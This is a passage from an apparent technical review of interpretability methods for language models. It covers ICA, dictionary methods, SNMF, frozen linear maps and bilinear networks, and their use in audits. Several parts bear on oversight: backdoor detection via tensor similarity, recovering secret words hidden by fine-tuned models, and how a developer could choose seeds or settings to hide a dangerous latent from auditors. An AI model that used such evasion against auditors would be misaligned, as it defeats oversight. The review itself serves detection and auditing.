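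The labellers had to test their ideas on new prompts. A component labelled "Gaming language" scores 21.5 at one token in a sentence about saving an attack until a dragon fight, making it the strongest component at that token. In a sentence with the same structure about dinner guests, it scores 0.16 and ranks 634th.

The paper describes the labellers as expert annotators, and its introduction suggests that they included the authors. A second annotator then wrote new test prompts for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partially supported. But this person had already seen the labels, so the test wasn't blind. The audit also had no comparison group, and the paper's main text doesn't report how many random directions or SAE latents the same people would have labelled. This matters because people are good at finding themes.

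Kurtosis may explain some of the components' readability. For each component, Liu and Han measured how many tokens, ending at the current one, the model needs as input before the component responds as it does with the full text. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.50. A component that responds to one word is easier to label from a few examples than one that depends on a whole paragraph. ICA may therefore be especially good at finding the features that are easiest to name.

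Liu and Han also found that ICA directions have higher kurtosis than the decoder directions of public SAEs. This is expected, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and SAE training doesn't. But SAE directions are still much less Gaussian than random ones, which suggests that the two methods detect some of the same structure.

### Are they useful?

*ICA Lens* includes two tests from SAEBench, a standard test suite for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept such as world news from only the $k$ most relevant features. ICA did about as well as public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat small versions of Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first part of the dictionary works on its own.

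The comparison with PCA is the cleanest because, when ICA keeps every dimension, both methods describe the activation with the same number of directions and lose almost nothing. A classifier given all the directions would have nearly the same information from either method, so ICA's advantage at small $k$ must come mostly from concentrating the relevant information in fewer directions.

In the other test, targeted probe perturbation, the researcher sets the $N$ most relevant features for one class to zero and rebuilds the activation. If the features are good, this damages the classifier for that class without affecting the others. ICA did better than SAEs when $N$ was small or medium, but as $N$ grew, SAEs matched it and sometimes did better. ICA has at most one direction per dimension, so zeroing many of them removes much of the activation, whereas an SAE has thousands of latents. Liu and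 Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings and shouldn't be relied on alone.

ICA takes less compute than training an SAE, but it doesn't find the same set of directions. For each component in the audit, Liu and Han looked up the most similar decoder direction in a public SAE. This table shows the components with the lowest, middle and highest similarity in each model.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
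|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

For scale, a component's best match among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. The typical component is therefore clearly related to some SAE latent, but its similarity is well below Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7. The least similar components are no closer to the SAE than random directions would be, and their best-matching latents were inactive on the examples where the components were strongest.

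In a sentence about visiting a bank, several of the ICA components that Liu and Han plotted stay active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the SAE latents mostly peak on a single word.

These results are much better than ICA's earlier reputation suggested. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used ICA as a baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and found its directions less interpretable than those from sparse dictionary learning. Liu and Han attribute this to the earlier work's use of a standard FastICA program without adjustments. On language-model activations, such a program can be slow, fail on many layers and return few usable components. They add that nobody had systematically tested ICA directions with human labels or practical tasks.

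This is plausible because the unadjusted method failed on 10 of GPT-2's 12 layers. But the main text doesn't use the improved pipeline to repeat the 2023 comparison, which would be the obvious check. The 2023 work also relied on automatic explanations, while *ICA Lens* relied on human ones, so SAEs could still be ahead on the original measure.

### Building a dictionary from real activations

ITDA and exemplar partitioning store some of a network's activations and use them to describe new ones, rather than searching for directions. ITDA rebuilds a new activation as a sum of stored ones, and exemplar partitioning assigns it to the nearest stored one.

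ITDA uses matching pursuit, an old algorithm for finding sparse sums. Starting with the whole activation as the remainder $r$, it picks the dictionary entry $d_j$ with the largest $|r\cdot d_j|$ and subtracts that part:

$$r \leftarrow r - (r\cdot d_j)\,d_j$$

It repeats this a fixed number of times. If the squared length of the final remainder exceeds a threshold, it adds the activation itself, scaled to length one, to the dictionary.

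The greedy choice can miss an exact reconstruction. If the dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the algorithm has two steps to rebuild the activation $(1,2)$, it first picks $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has the largest dot product with the activation, 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times this entry leaves $(-0.32, 0.24)$. The algorithm then picks $(1,0)$ with a strength of −0.32, which leaves an error of 0.0576. Using $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would have rebuilt the activation exactly, so with a threshold of 0.05, ITDA would add an entry it doesn't need.

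Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this mistake by refitting the strengths of all the chosen directions after each step. In the example, it would find an exact code, $2.5\,(0.6,0.8) - 0.5\,(1,0)$, and add nothing to the dictionary. The choice of algorithm can therefore change the dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe ordinary matching pursuit in their text but specify the orthogonal version in their pseudocode for building the dictionary.

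Leask and colleagues tested the reconstructions by putting them back into the model and measuring how much worse it predicted the next token. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Part of the reason may be that an ITDA entry is a complete activation, including everything the network represented at that token, whereas an SAE can learn a direction that never occurs alone. They don't recommend replacing SAEs where good ones already exist.

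Each entry is labeled with the text and token that produced it, which is convenient but can mislead. For example, one entry from Llama 3.1 70B came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, but it responds to offers of help, especially with homework, and not to the word "a". Decompositions can also be hard to read. The code for a token in a patent about cameras includes activations from other patents, a text about pregnancy and a programming question in Portuguese, and it isn't obvious what each contributes.

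The labels are more useful for comparing models. Two models' activations are not directly comparable, but one can run the same texts through both and check which tokens enter each dictionary. Leask and colleagues divide the number of shared entries by the number in either dictionary:

$$S = \frac{|D_0 \cap D_1|}{|D_0 \cup D_1|}$$

The test was to match each layer in one copy of GPT-2 to the same layer in another copy trained from different starting weights. The table shows the share of correct matches for ITDA and three earlier methods.

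| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

SVCCA and CKA compare activations by their overall statistical structure. Relative representations compare them by their similarity to a fixed set of example inputs, which is close to ITDA's approach. ITDA performs negligibly better than relative representations on the small model and clearly better on the medium one. Between whole models, the overlap was 0.56 to 0.59 for two copies of the same size and 0.46 to 0.47 for copies of different sizes, so most of the overlap is not specific to the model's size. Some of it may only reflect which tokens in the texts are unusual.

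### Regions instead of sums

Exemplar partitioning first subtracts a common centre from every activation and scales the result to length one, so only its direction matters. The user sets the resolution as a percentile of the distances between pairs of activations in a calibration sample. At the 1st percentile, two activations count as close if their distance is in the smallest 1%. The procedure stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new region. The dictionary's size results from these choices and the text. At the 1st percentile, it was 20,295 regions in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 5,796 in layer 20 of the chat version.

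Rumbelow keeps each stored example fixed. Clustering methods more commonly represent a region by the running average of its members, but she found that this made some regions drift towards the overall mean and absorb most of the data. She still saves the averages for later use.

On AxBench, the best of her dictionaries scored 0.937. The comparable SAE method, which also uses labelled texts to pick one entry per concept, scored 0.911, although it had almost three times as many entries to choose from. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents, which if anything should help the SAE. A linear classifier trained on each concept's labelled texts scored 0.946.

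This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but the word-counting classifier scored 0.931, so the benchmark may mostly test vocabulary recognition. The dictionary also needed the regions' averages to reach 0.937, and scored only 0.832 with the stored examples, which are the real activations that make the dictionaries easy to trace and compare.

Replacing an activation with its region also discards much of its information. Rumbelow replaced each token's activation with the identity of its region and trained classifiers on how often each region occurred in a text. Accuracy was 0.79 with 203 regions and about 0.87 with 20,295, compared with 0.96 for the original activations. Rebuilding an activation from its single region in the smaller dictionary explained only about half of the variance. Rumbelow says the method isn't a decomposition into parts, because an activation close to two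 regions is not the sum of the two.

Her most interesting application uses 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. She looked for regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original. For each region, she ranked every vocabulary token by its similarity to the region's average. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in two more the top tokens were clearly related to it.

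However, she needed to know the secret to pick the right region. When she considered only the two regions where the trained model's activations were most over-represented, the secret was among the top four tokens in 13 models. An investigator who didn't know the word would still have to decide which of those tokens mattered. In a separate test, giving another model the decoded tokens from the highest-ranked region improved its guesses for three secret words and worsened them for two.

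### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked inside the MLP instead of the residual stream. They collected the hidden neurons' activations in a matrix $A$ with one column per token and factored it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, described as a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ holds the features' strengths on each token. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). Ordinary NMF wouldn't work because neurons in these models can have negative activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that making the activations non-negative first may distort their structure.

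The fit starts with random matrices and alternates between two updates. With $Y$ fixed, the best $Z$ is an ordinary least-squares solution. With $Z$ fixed, the algorithm multiplies every entry of $Y$ by a non-negative number:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^TA]^+ + [Z^TZ]^-\,Y}{[Z^TA]^- + [Z^TZ]^+\,Y}}$$

Here $[M]^+$ holds the positive entries of $M$ and $[M]^-$ holds the absolute values of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere, and the division is entry by entry. Suppose there is one feature and one token, with $Z^TA = 6$ and $Z^TZ = 4$. If the strength starts at 1, the first update gives $\sqrt{6/4} \approx 1.22$, the second gives 1.36, and later updates approach the least-squares answer, 1.5. If $Z^TA$ were −6, the least-squares answer would be negative, and the update would set the strength to zero.

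To make the groups small, Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest entries in each column of $Z$. Multiplying a column by the MLP's output matrix then gives the direction that the group writes to the residual stream.

The SNMF experiments fitted 100 to 400 features per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the texts where it was strongest. Each feature was then tested on five generated sentences that matched its description and five that didn't, by comparing its average similarity to the two groups. More than 75% of features were more similar to the matching sentences. This test is easy to pass, because any difference counts, however small, and about half of all random features would probably pass. In a fairer comparison between methods, SNMF did about as well as large public SAEs or better.

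SNMF also outperformed SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features. This comparison favors SNMF because people normally train SAEs with thousands of latents on far more text.

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini judged whether the result expressed the concept and was still fluent. They report that SNMF features did better than the public SAEs and than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Steering is stronger evidence than detection because it changes the model's behaviour. However, they kept only the best result for each feature from 14 combinations of strength and sign, so the test shows what a feature can do at its best setting.

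Applying SNMF again to the features it found merged narrow ones, such as JavaScript and Python, into a broader one for programming. Related features, such as the days of the week, share a core group of neurons and differ in a few others. An SAE on the residual stream wouldn't directly show the shared neurons because its latents aren't defined by neurons.

However, SNMF works with neurons, and as noted earlier, one can rescale the neurons in a gated MLP without changing the model's output. SNMF minimises the total squared error over all neurons, so neurons with larger activations have more influence on the groups. Its rule for keeping the largest entries also depends on the scale. SNMF could therefore find different features in two versions of Llama that compute the same function.

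According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, semi-nonnegative factorisation is competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but researchers have done few systematic comparisons at large scale.

### Would a second fit give the same result?

Each of these methods leaves the researcher with many choices to make. The table lists the main ones, apart from the text itself.

| Method | Settings | Random start or order | Test of repeated fits |
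|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Centring and scaling | None | None in *ICA Lens*'s main text |
| ICA (Liu and Han) | Scaling; number of directions; convergence rule; iteration limit | Random initial rotation | None in the main text |
| ITDA (Leask and colleagues) | Error threshold; entries per activation; version of matching pursuit | Order of the data; initial dictionary | None on the same model |
| Exemplar partitioning (Rumbelow) | Distance percentile; calibration sample; stopping rule | Order of the data | Five orders at each of three resolutions, on one layer |
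| SNMF (Shafran and colleagues) | Number of features; share of neurons kept | Random initial matrices | None in the concept-detection results |

Shafran and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the initial matrices. The comparison is useful, but equally good scores from different initial matrices wouldn't show that the features were the same.

Leask and colleagues built ITDA dictionaries from successive checkpoints of three Pythia models and compared each with the dictionary from the last checkpoint, which gives some indirect evidence on stability. In the first two layers, the dictionaries became identical during the last third of training, but those for later layers didn't converge in this way. A small change in the network's weights can therefore leave a dictionary unchanged, at least in early layers. The comparison doesn't show how changing the order of the data would affect the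 dictionary, though Leask and colleagues suspect that the order could be very important.

Rumbelow's is the only direct test. She also offers a way to predict which regions will reappear without building a second dictionary. If a region has $n$ members and the average of their unit vectors has length $c$, the statistic is

$$D = \log_{10}(n c^2)$$

so large regions with similar members score highest. Its rank correlation with how well a region reappears was 0.67 to 0.69. The logarithm of $n$ alone gave 0.62 to 0.65, so most of the predictive power comes from a region's size. A rare but important concept is likely to have a small region, and someone who discards low-scoring regions, as Rumbelow suggests, could throw it away.

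Repeating the fit would be most informative for ICA. If activations met the conditions of its uniqueness theorem, successful fits from different random starts should return nearly the same directions, given enough data. Fitting one layer ten times and matching the components would therefore test both the method's main assumption and its repeatability. The components that Liu and Han flag as unstable would be natural to check first.

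## Can a network's computation be decomposed exactly?

The SVD splits a weight matrix into pieces that sum exactly to the original, but their separate contributions no longer sum to the network's output once the network applies a nonlinear function. Two approaches handle this without training a second model to approximate the network. One freezes the nonlinear parts at the values they take on a single prompt, and the other uses a different kind of MLP whose only nonlinear step is a multiplication.

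### Freezing the network at one prompt

The frozen derivative from earlier is an example of the first approach. For a neuron that computes $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, the frozen slope at $x = 2$ is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct output of 1.762. The ordinary derivative there is 1.091 because it also counts how the sigmoid changes with $x$, so multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is not the neuron's output.

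Normalisation makes the difference more extreme. RMSNorm divides $(3,4)$ by 3.54 to give about $(0.85, 1.13)$. Scaling the input by any positive number doesn't change the output, so multiplying the ordinary derivative by the input gives zero. Freezing the divisor at 3.54 before taking the derivative gives the correct output. In attention, the method freezes the weights that determine how much one token contributes to another, so the output is linear in the value vectors.

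After these steps the whole network becomes a sum with one matrix per input token:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$ and $y$ is the model's final output vector. The method needs a model without bias terms, because a bias contributes to the output even when the input is zero.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the published version of this work, tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At 64-bit precision the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, while the ordinary derivative gave results far from the true output.

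Such a small error shows that the algebra and the code are right, but not that the matrices explain anything. For any single input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^T/\|x\|^2$ also sends $x$ to $y$ exactly, and we can write it down without looking inside the network. Any evidence that Golden's matrices explain the network must therefore come from their contents.

### What the frozen matrices contain

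Golden takes the SVD of each $J_i$ and decodes the singular vectors into tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output singular vectors decode to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The input singular vectors decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the prompt.

The same procedure works on the output of each layer. Qwen 3 14B continues the prompt with "only". Its early layers decode to nothing intelligible, but by layer 25 the lists contain words like "bridge", "exit" and "longest". Later layers add "coast", "span" and "deck", as well as place names such as Memphis and Kuwait.

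The singular values of these matrices are also very uneven. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of $102/100 = 1.02$. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation.

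That doesn't quite follow, because here too a direction's contribution depends on the input as well as on its strength. Deleting the weak directions and checking whether the prediction stays the same would be a more direct test. In many of the 100 phrases, the strongest output direction mostly decoded to common words and punctuation, much as Millidge and Black found for the weights of attention heads.

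Golden also used the matrices for steering. He computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to the starting vectors of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Given the prompt "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a Golden Gate trail in the Grand Canyon.

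Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content. But these are pilot results with one example for each of three models, and a matrix from one prompt is no longer exact on another. A simpler explanation is that the matrix works much like an ordinary steering vector, which would be the case if nearly all of its strength lies in one direction, since it would then write roughly the same vector (up to scale) whatever its input. Comparing the matrix with such a steering vector would show whether it adds anything.

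### What happens when the prompt changes

A frozen matrix gives the right output for its own prompt but can mispredict the effect of changing the input, even slightly. For the same neuron with an input of $-2$, the sigmoid is 0.119 and the output is $-0.238$. If the input rises to $-1.9$, the frozen slope predicts that the output will rise to $-0.226$, but it falls to $-0.247$, so the predicted change has the wrong sign.

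Golden acknowledges that the matrices change drastically a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because prompts consist of whole tokens. Prompts do consist of whole tokens, but replacing or deleting one is a larger change, and often the one researchers care about. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two tokens with values 4 and 2. Its output is 3, and the frozen map attributes 2 of that to the first token and 1 to the second. If we delete the first token, all the attention goes to the second, and the output is 2 rather than the 1 that the frozen map attributed to it.

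Networks with plain ReLUs are easier to decompose because nothing needs to be frozen. Arcadia Science, a biotechnology company that uses linear mappings to interpret models of gene expression, notes that the ordinary derivative of a ReLU network reproduces its output exactly (again assuming there are no biases). A ReLU has slope 0 when it is off and slope 1 when it is on, so the derivative is the same matrix for nearby inputs until a neuron switches on or off.

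### Exact but not canonical

When a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the analyst has to choose which one to freeze. For example, $y = x_1x_2$ equals 6 at the point $(2,3)$. Freezing $x_1$ at 2 gives the linear map $2x_2$, which attributes the whole output to $x_2$. Freezing $x_2$ at 3 gives $3x_1$, which attributes it all to $x_1$. Both maps are exact at this point, and so is their average, $1.5x_1 + x_2$.

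Gated MLPs contain such a product. If a neuron's gate reading is 2 and its up-projection reading is 3, the output is $1.762 \times 3 = 5.29$. Golden freezes the gating term, leaving a map that multiplies the up-projection reading by 1.762. One could instead freeze the up-projection and the sigmoid, and multiply the gate reading by $3 \times 0.881 = 2.64$. The output is the same, but this map depends on a different direction in the residual stream, so its SVD would generally differ.

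Attention involves a similar choice. Freezing the attention weights credits only the tokens whose values the head copies, not the tokens that made it attend to them.

A fixed rule makes the method repeatable, and Golden's rule is a natural one. The weight rewritings considered earlier also leave the matrices unchanged. But another rule could decompose the computation on the same prompt into different parts just as exactly, so an error of $10^{-13}$ can't show which decomposition is right.

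### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this choice by changing the network. Their MLP is a gated MLP without the SiLU:

$$y = P\left[(Wx)\odot(Vx)\right]$$

Choose a direction $u$ in the output, such as the score for one class of image. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ for hidden neuron $a$, and $c_a$ is how much that neuron writes along $u$, then

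$$u\cdot y = \sum_a c_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^TMx, \qquad M = \sum_a c_a\, w_av_a^T$$

$M$ is usually not symmetric, but only its symmetric part matters. Since $x^TMx$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, $x^TM^Tx$. We can therefore replace $M$ with $Q = \tfrac12(M+M^T)$ without changing the output for any $x$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

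$$u\cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each term measures how much of one pattern the input contains, squares that amount, and adds the result to the output or subtracts it. The formula holds for every input, and it needs no data or further training once the network is trained.

For $x_1x_2$, the matrix $Q$ has zeros on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, scaled to length one, with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$:

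$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

At $(2,3)$ this gives $6.25 - 0.25 = 6$. At $(2,0)$ the two terms are $1$ and $-1$, which cancel, as they should when one factor is zero.

This decomposition has a much better claim to be canonical. The function determines $Q$ completely: for two inputs, the off-diagonal entry is $\tfrac12[f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1)]$, which uses only outputs. Reordering the hidden neurons, swapping $W$ and $V$, or multiplying a row of $W$ by a number while dividing the same row of $V$ by it all leave $Q$ unchanged. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give the general result for networks built from such products. Two of them compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised weight tensors are equal. (A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number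 of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two.)

Even so, the eigenvectors are unique only because we require them to be perpendicular. Without that requirement,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12x_1+x_2\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12x_1-x_2\right)^2$$

is just as exact for every input. As with the SVD, the perpendicular answer can also miss the concepts: if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the meaningful features, each eigenvector mixes them equally. Pearce and colleagues say that there is no guarantee that each eigenvector has a single meaning, and that perpendicularity may become a problem when many eigenvalues matter.

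### Images

Pearce and colleagues first trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer each on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For each digit, most of the 512 eigenvalues were negligible. The strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detected its bottom curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

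The top eigenvectors of models trained from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and weaker eigenvectors were generally less similar. This variation comes from the networks, since the decomposition uses no seed.

The eigenvectors also exposed a flaw in models trained without added noise, where some eigenvectors focused on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a pattern that caused misclassifications, using only pixels that are active in less than 1% of images. They built the pattern from the weights alone, without running the model. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network does, even on inputs unlike its training data.

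### Language

A classifier has one obvious output direction per class, but a middle layer of a language model has none. For their language results, Pearce and colleagues therefore took output directions from SAEs, which makes the decomposition depend on a seed and a dataset again. An SVD of the whole tensor can supply output directions without an SAE, but they demonstrate this only on digits.

Pearce and colleagues' main example, a circuit they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One SAE latent responds to phrases like "not safe" and makes positive words more likely. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$, which are close to the equal and opposite eigenvalues for the product $x_1x_2$. Consistent with that product, a negative word or a negation alone has little effect on the latent, but together they activate it. The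 two eigenvectors predict the latent's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when it is active.

They also tested many latents in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most latents, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on the tokens where the latent was active. But the correlation depends heavily on how long the SAE has trained. In one experiment, training 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. In Bright Liu's experiments, agreement between seeds also kept improving long after reconstruction had levelled off.

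### What the architecture costs

This method doesn't work directly on existing models with standard MLPs, so its practical value depends partly on how well bilinear models perform. In Pearce and colleagues' small language models, the loss after the same number of passes through the data was 1.337 for bilinear MLPs and 1.321 for SwiGLU, the usual gated MLP with SiLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear version's loss. After the same training time, the losses were almost equal, at 1.337 and 1.336.

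An existing model can also become bilinear through further training. Pearce and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ and gradually lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always $\tfrac12$, so the gate is linear. After 400 million tokens the loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy trained the same way with its original gate, and the gap was still shrinking. However, the result is a new model, and its decomposition doesn't necessarily describe the original.

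In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with about 500 million parameters and found practically no difference between bilinear MLPs and SwiGLU. Decomposing the whole transformer exactly also requires replacing the softmax in attention with a product, and models with both changes needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs personally estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better, because the bilinear attention had more parameters and the comparison assumed equal speed per step. His smaller models did much worse with bilinear attention, possibly because the settings had been tuned for softmax. All of the models were much smaller than frontier models.

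### More than one layer

Stacking bilinear layers complicates the algebra because each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so three layers can multiply eight inputs together. The tensor for a degree-eight polynomial in 256 inputs would have about $10^{19}$ entries per output. Tensors with more than two indices also generally can't be split into perpendicular directions as a symmetric matrix can.

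*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by never writing out the full tensor. Its algorithm works upwards from the input, splitting each layer into an orthogonal part and a remainder, and merging the remainder into the next layer. Then, at each connection between layers, it finds the directions that matter most to the network's tensor as a whole and drops the weak ones.

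In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, this removed about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. The effective number of dimensions at the four connections was between 2 and 13, compared with 83 to 229 for an ordinary SVD, so analyzing one layer at a time misses most of the structure. But the first two layers were almost linear, which made this network unusually easy to interpret. The algorithm also ranks directions by the weights alone, and its error bound applies to the tensor, not to the loss. In the paper's results, its networks are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, although the paper says they match the accuracy of ordinary networks.

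Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same structure to compare networks. Their tensor similarity is a cosine similarity between symmetrised tensors, and it equals 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's. They tested it by adding a backdoor to a house-number classifier, training it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The table shows how well each measure separates checkpoints from before and after the backdoor was added, calculated as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

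| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, only an earlier checkpoint to compare against. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments show more thoroughly that the method detects a change than that it identifies the components responsible.

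### Approximating an ordinary MLP

Another option is to keep the ordinary network and approximate its MLPs with quadratic functions, which have the same kind of eigenvectors. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives such approximations from a formula, without gradient descent. The method works on existing models, but its results are approximate.

A single ReLU shows what goes wrong. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the quadratic with the smallest average squared error is about

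$$0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x^2$$

The approximation correctly gives 2.0 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = -2$. At $x = 4$ it gives 5.4 instead of 4, and at $x = -4$ it gives 1.4 instead of 0. It is good for typical inputs but gets worse for unusual ones, so its eigenvectors could miss rare behaviour that an exact decomposition would include.

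## What does determinism add to reproducibility and auditing?

In an audit, someone outside a company checks the company's claims about its model, such as the claim that the model has no direction for some dangerous behaviour. If the claim rests on a decomposition, the auditor needs to tell a false claim from a harmless difference between two runs of the same method.

### The argument and its premises

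The case for deterministic methods has three premises:

1. The auditor has the same weights as the developer, and the same text if the method needs any.
2. The specification fixes every step of the method.
3. No step depends on a random choice that the specification leaves open.

An auditor who runs a deterministic method on the same weights and data, following the same specification, should get the developer's result, apart from rounding. If the results differ, the cause must be the weights, the data or the specification (or a mistake in following it), and the auditor can check these one at a time. If both sides had trained their own SAEs from different seeds, a missing latent would prove very little, because many latents don't recur across seeds.

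The first premise often fails, since companies with closed models usually don't release the weights. The third is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a method only has to be repeatable, not canonical. ITDA satisfies it if the developer publishes the data order, and an SAE does if the developer publishes the seed.

### Why not just publish the SAE?

Training-free methods have no real advantage for checking a stated result. A developer who uses an SAE can publish the trained dictionary, and an auditor can then run the encoder on the same text and check whether a latent fires where the developer said it would. This check requires no training, so it is about as repeatable as an SVD. If the developer also publishes the seed, code and data order, the auditor can retrain the SAE to confirm that nobody edited it after training, as long as the auditor's hardware gives the same numbers.

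But neither step shows whether another equally good dictionary would support the same finding. Suppose a latent for a dangerous topic appears in half of all training runs. A developer who trains five SAEs has a 97% chance of getting at least one without it, and could publish that one along with its seed. An auditor could then reproduce every published number. An honest developer who trains only one SAE has a 50% chance of missing the latent and no way to notice.

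An auditor can deal with this by choosing the seeds, or by training several SAEs if time and compute allow. A method with no seed avoids the problem without this extra work, but it still has other settings to choose. ICA requires a choice of scaling and number of directions, and exemplar partitioning requires a choice of distance. A developer could also search these settings for a convenient answer, since trying twenty settings of a method that needs little compute is easier than training twenty SAEs. The auditor and developer should therefore agree on the settings before either sees the results.

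### What to record

The second premise requires more detail than a typical methods section provides. This table lists what an auditor would need.

| Item | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of each file; the agreed normal form | The two sides analyse different models, or equivalent models with different singular directions |
| Data | A hash of the text; its order; the tokenizer; which tokens count | PCA and ICA get a different sample, and greedy methods a different order |
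| Preprocessing | Centring, scaling and treatment of outliers | ICA converges on different layers |
| Settings | Number of directions, thresholds, stopping rule, any seed | The method returns a different number of parts |
| Arithmetic | Number format at each step; software versions; type of processor | Rounding differs |
| Conventions | Order of the directions; a sign rule, such as making the largest entry positive | Identical results look different |
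| Tolerance | The largest difference that counts as agreement | Nobody can say whether the check passed |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Because the hash depends on the file rather than the function the network computes, two copies of a network that behave identically can have different hashes. The record therefore also needs a normal form, a standard way to write the weights before decomposing them. It might fold in the normalisation gains and scale every column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to length one. Other conventions would be just as reasonable, but for an audit the choice hardly matters as long as the developer can't make it after seeing the results each one gives.

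The tolerance should depend on the gaps between strengths. If a direction's strength is far from its neighbours', the two sides can compare that direction alone. If several directions have nearly equal strengths, the two sides should compare the subspace those directions span.

### Why two machines can disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. BF16, a 16-bit format that is common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and 257 rounds to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore gives

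$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

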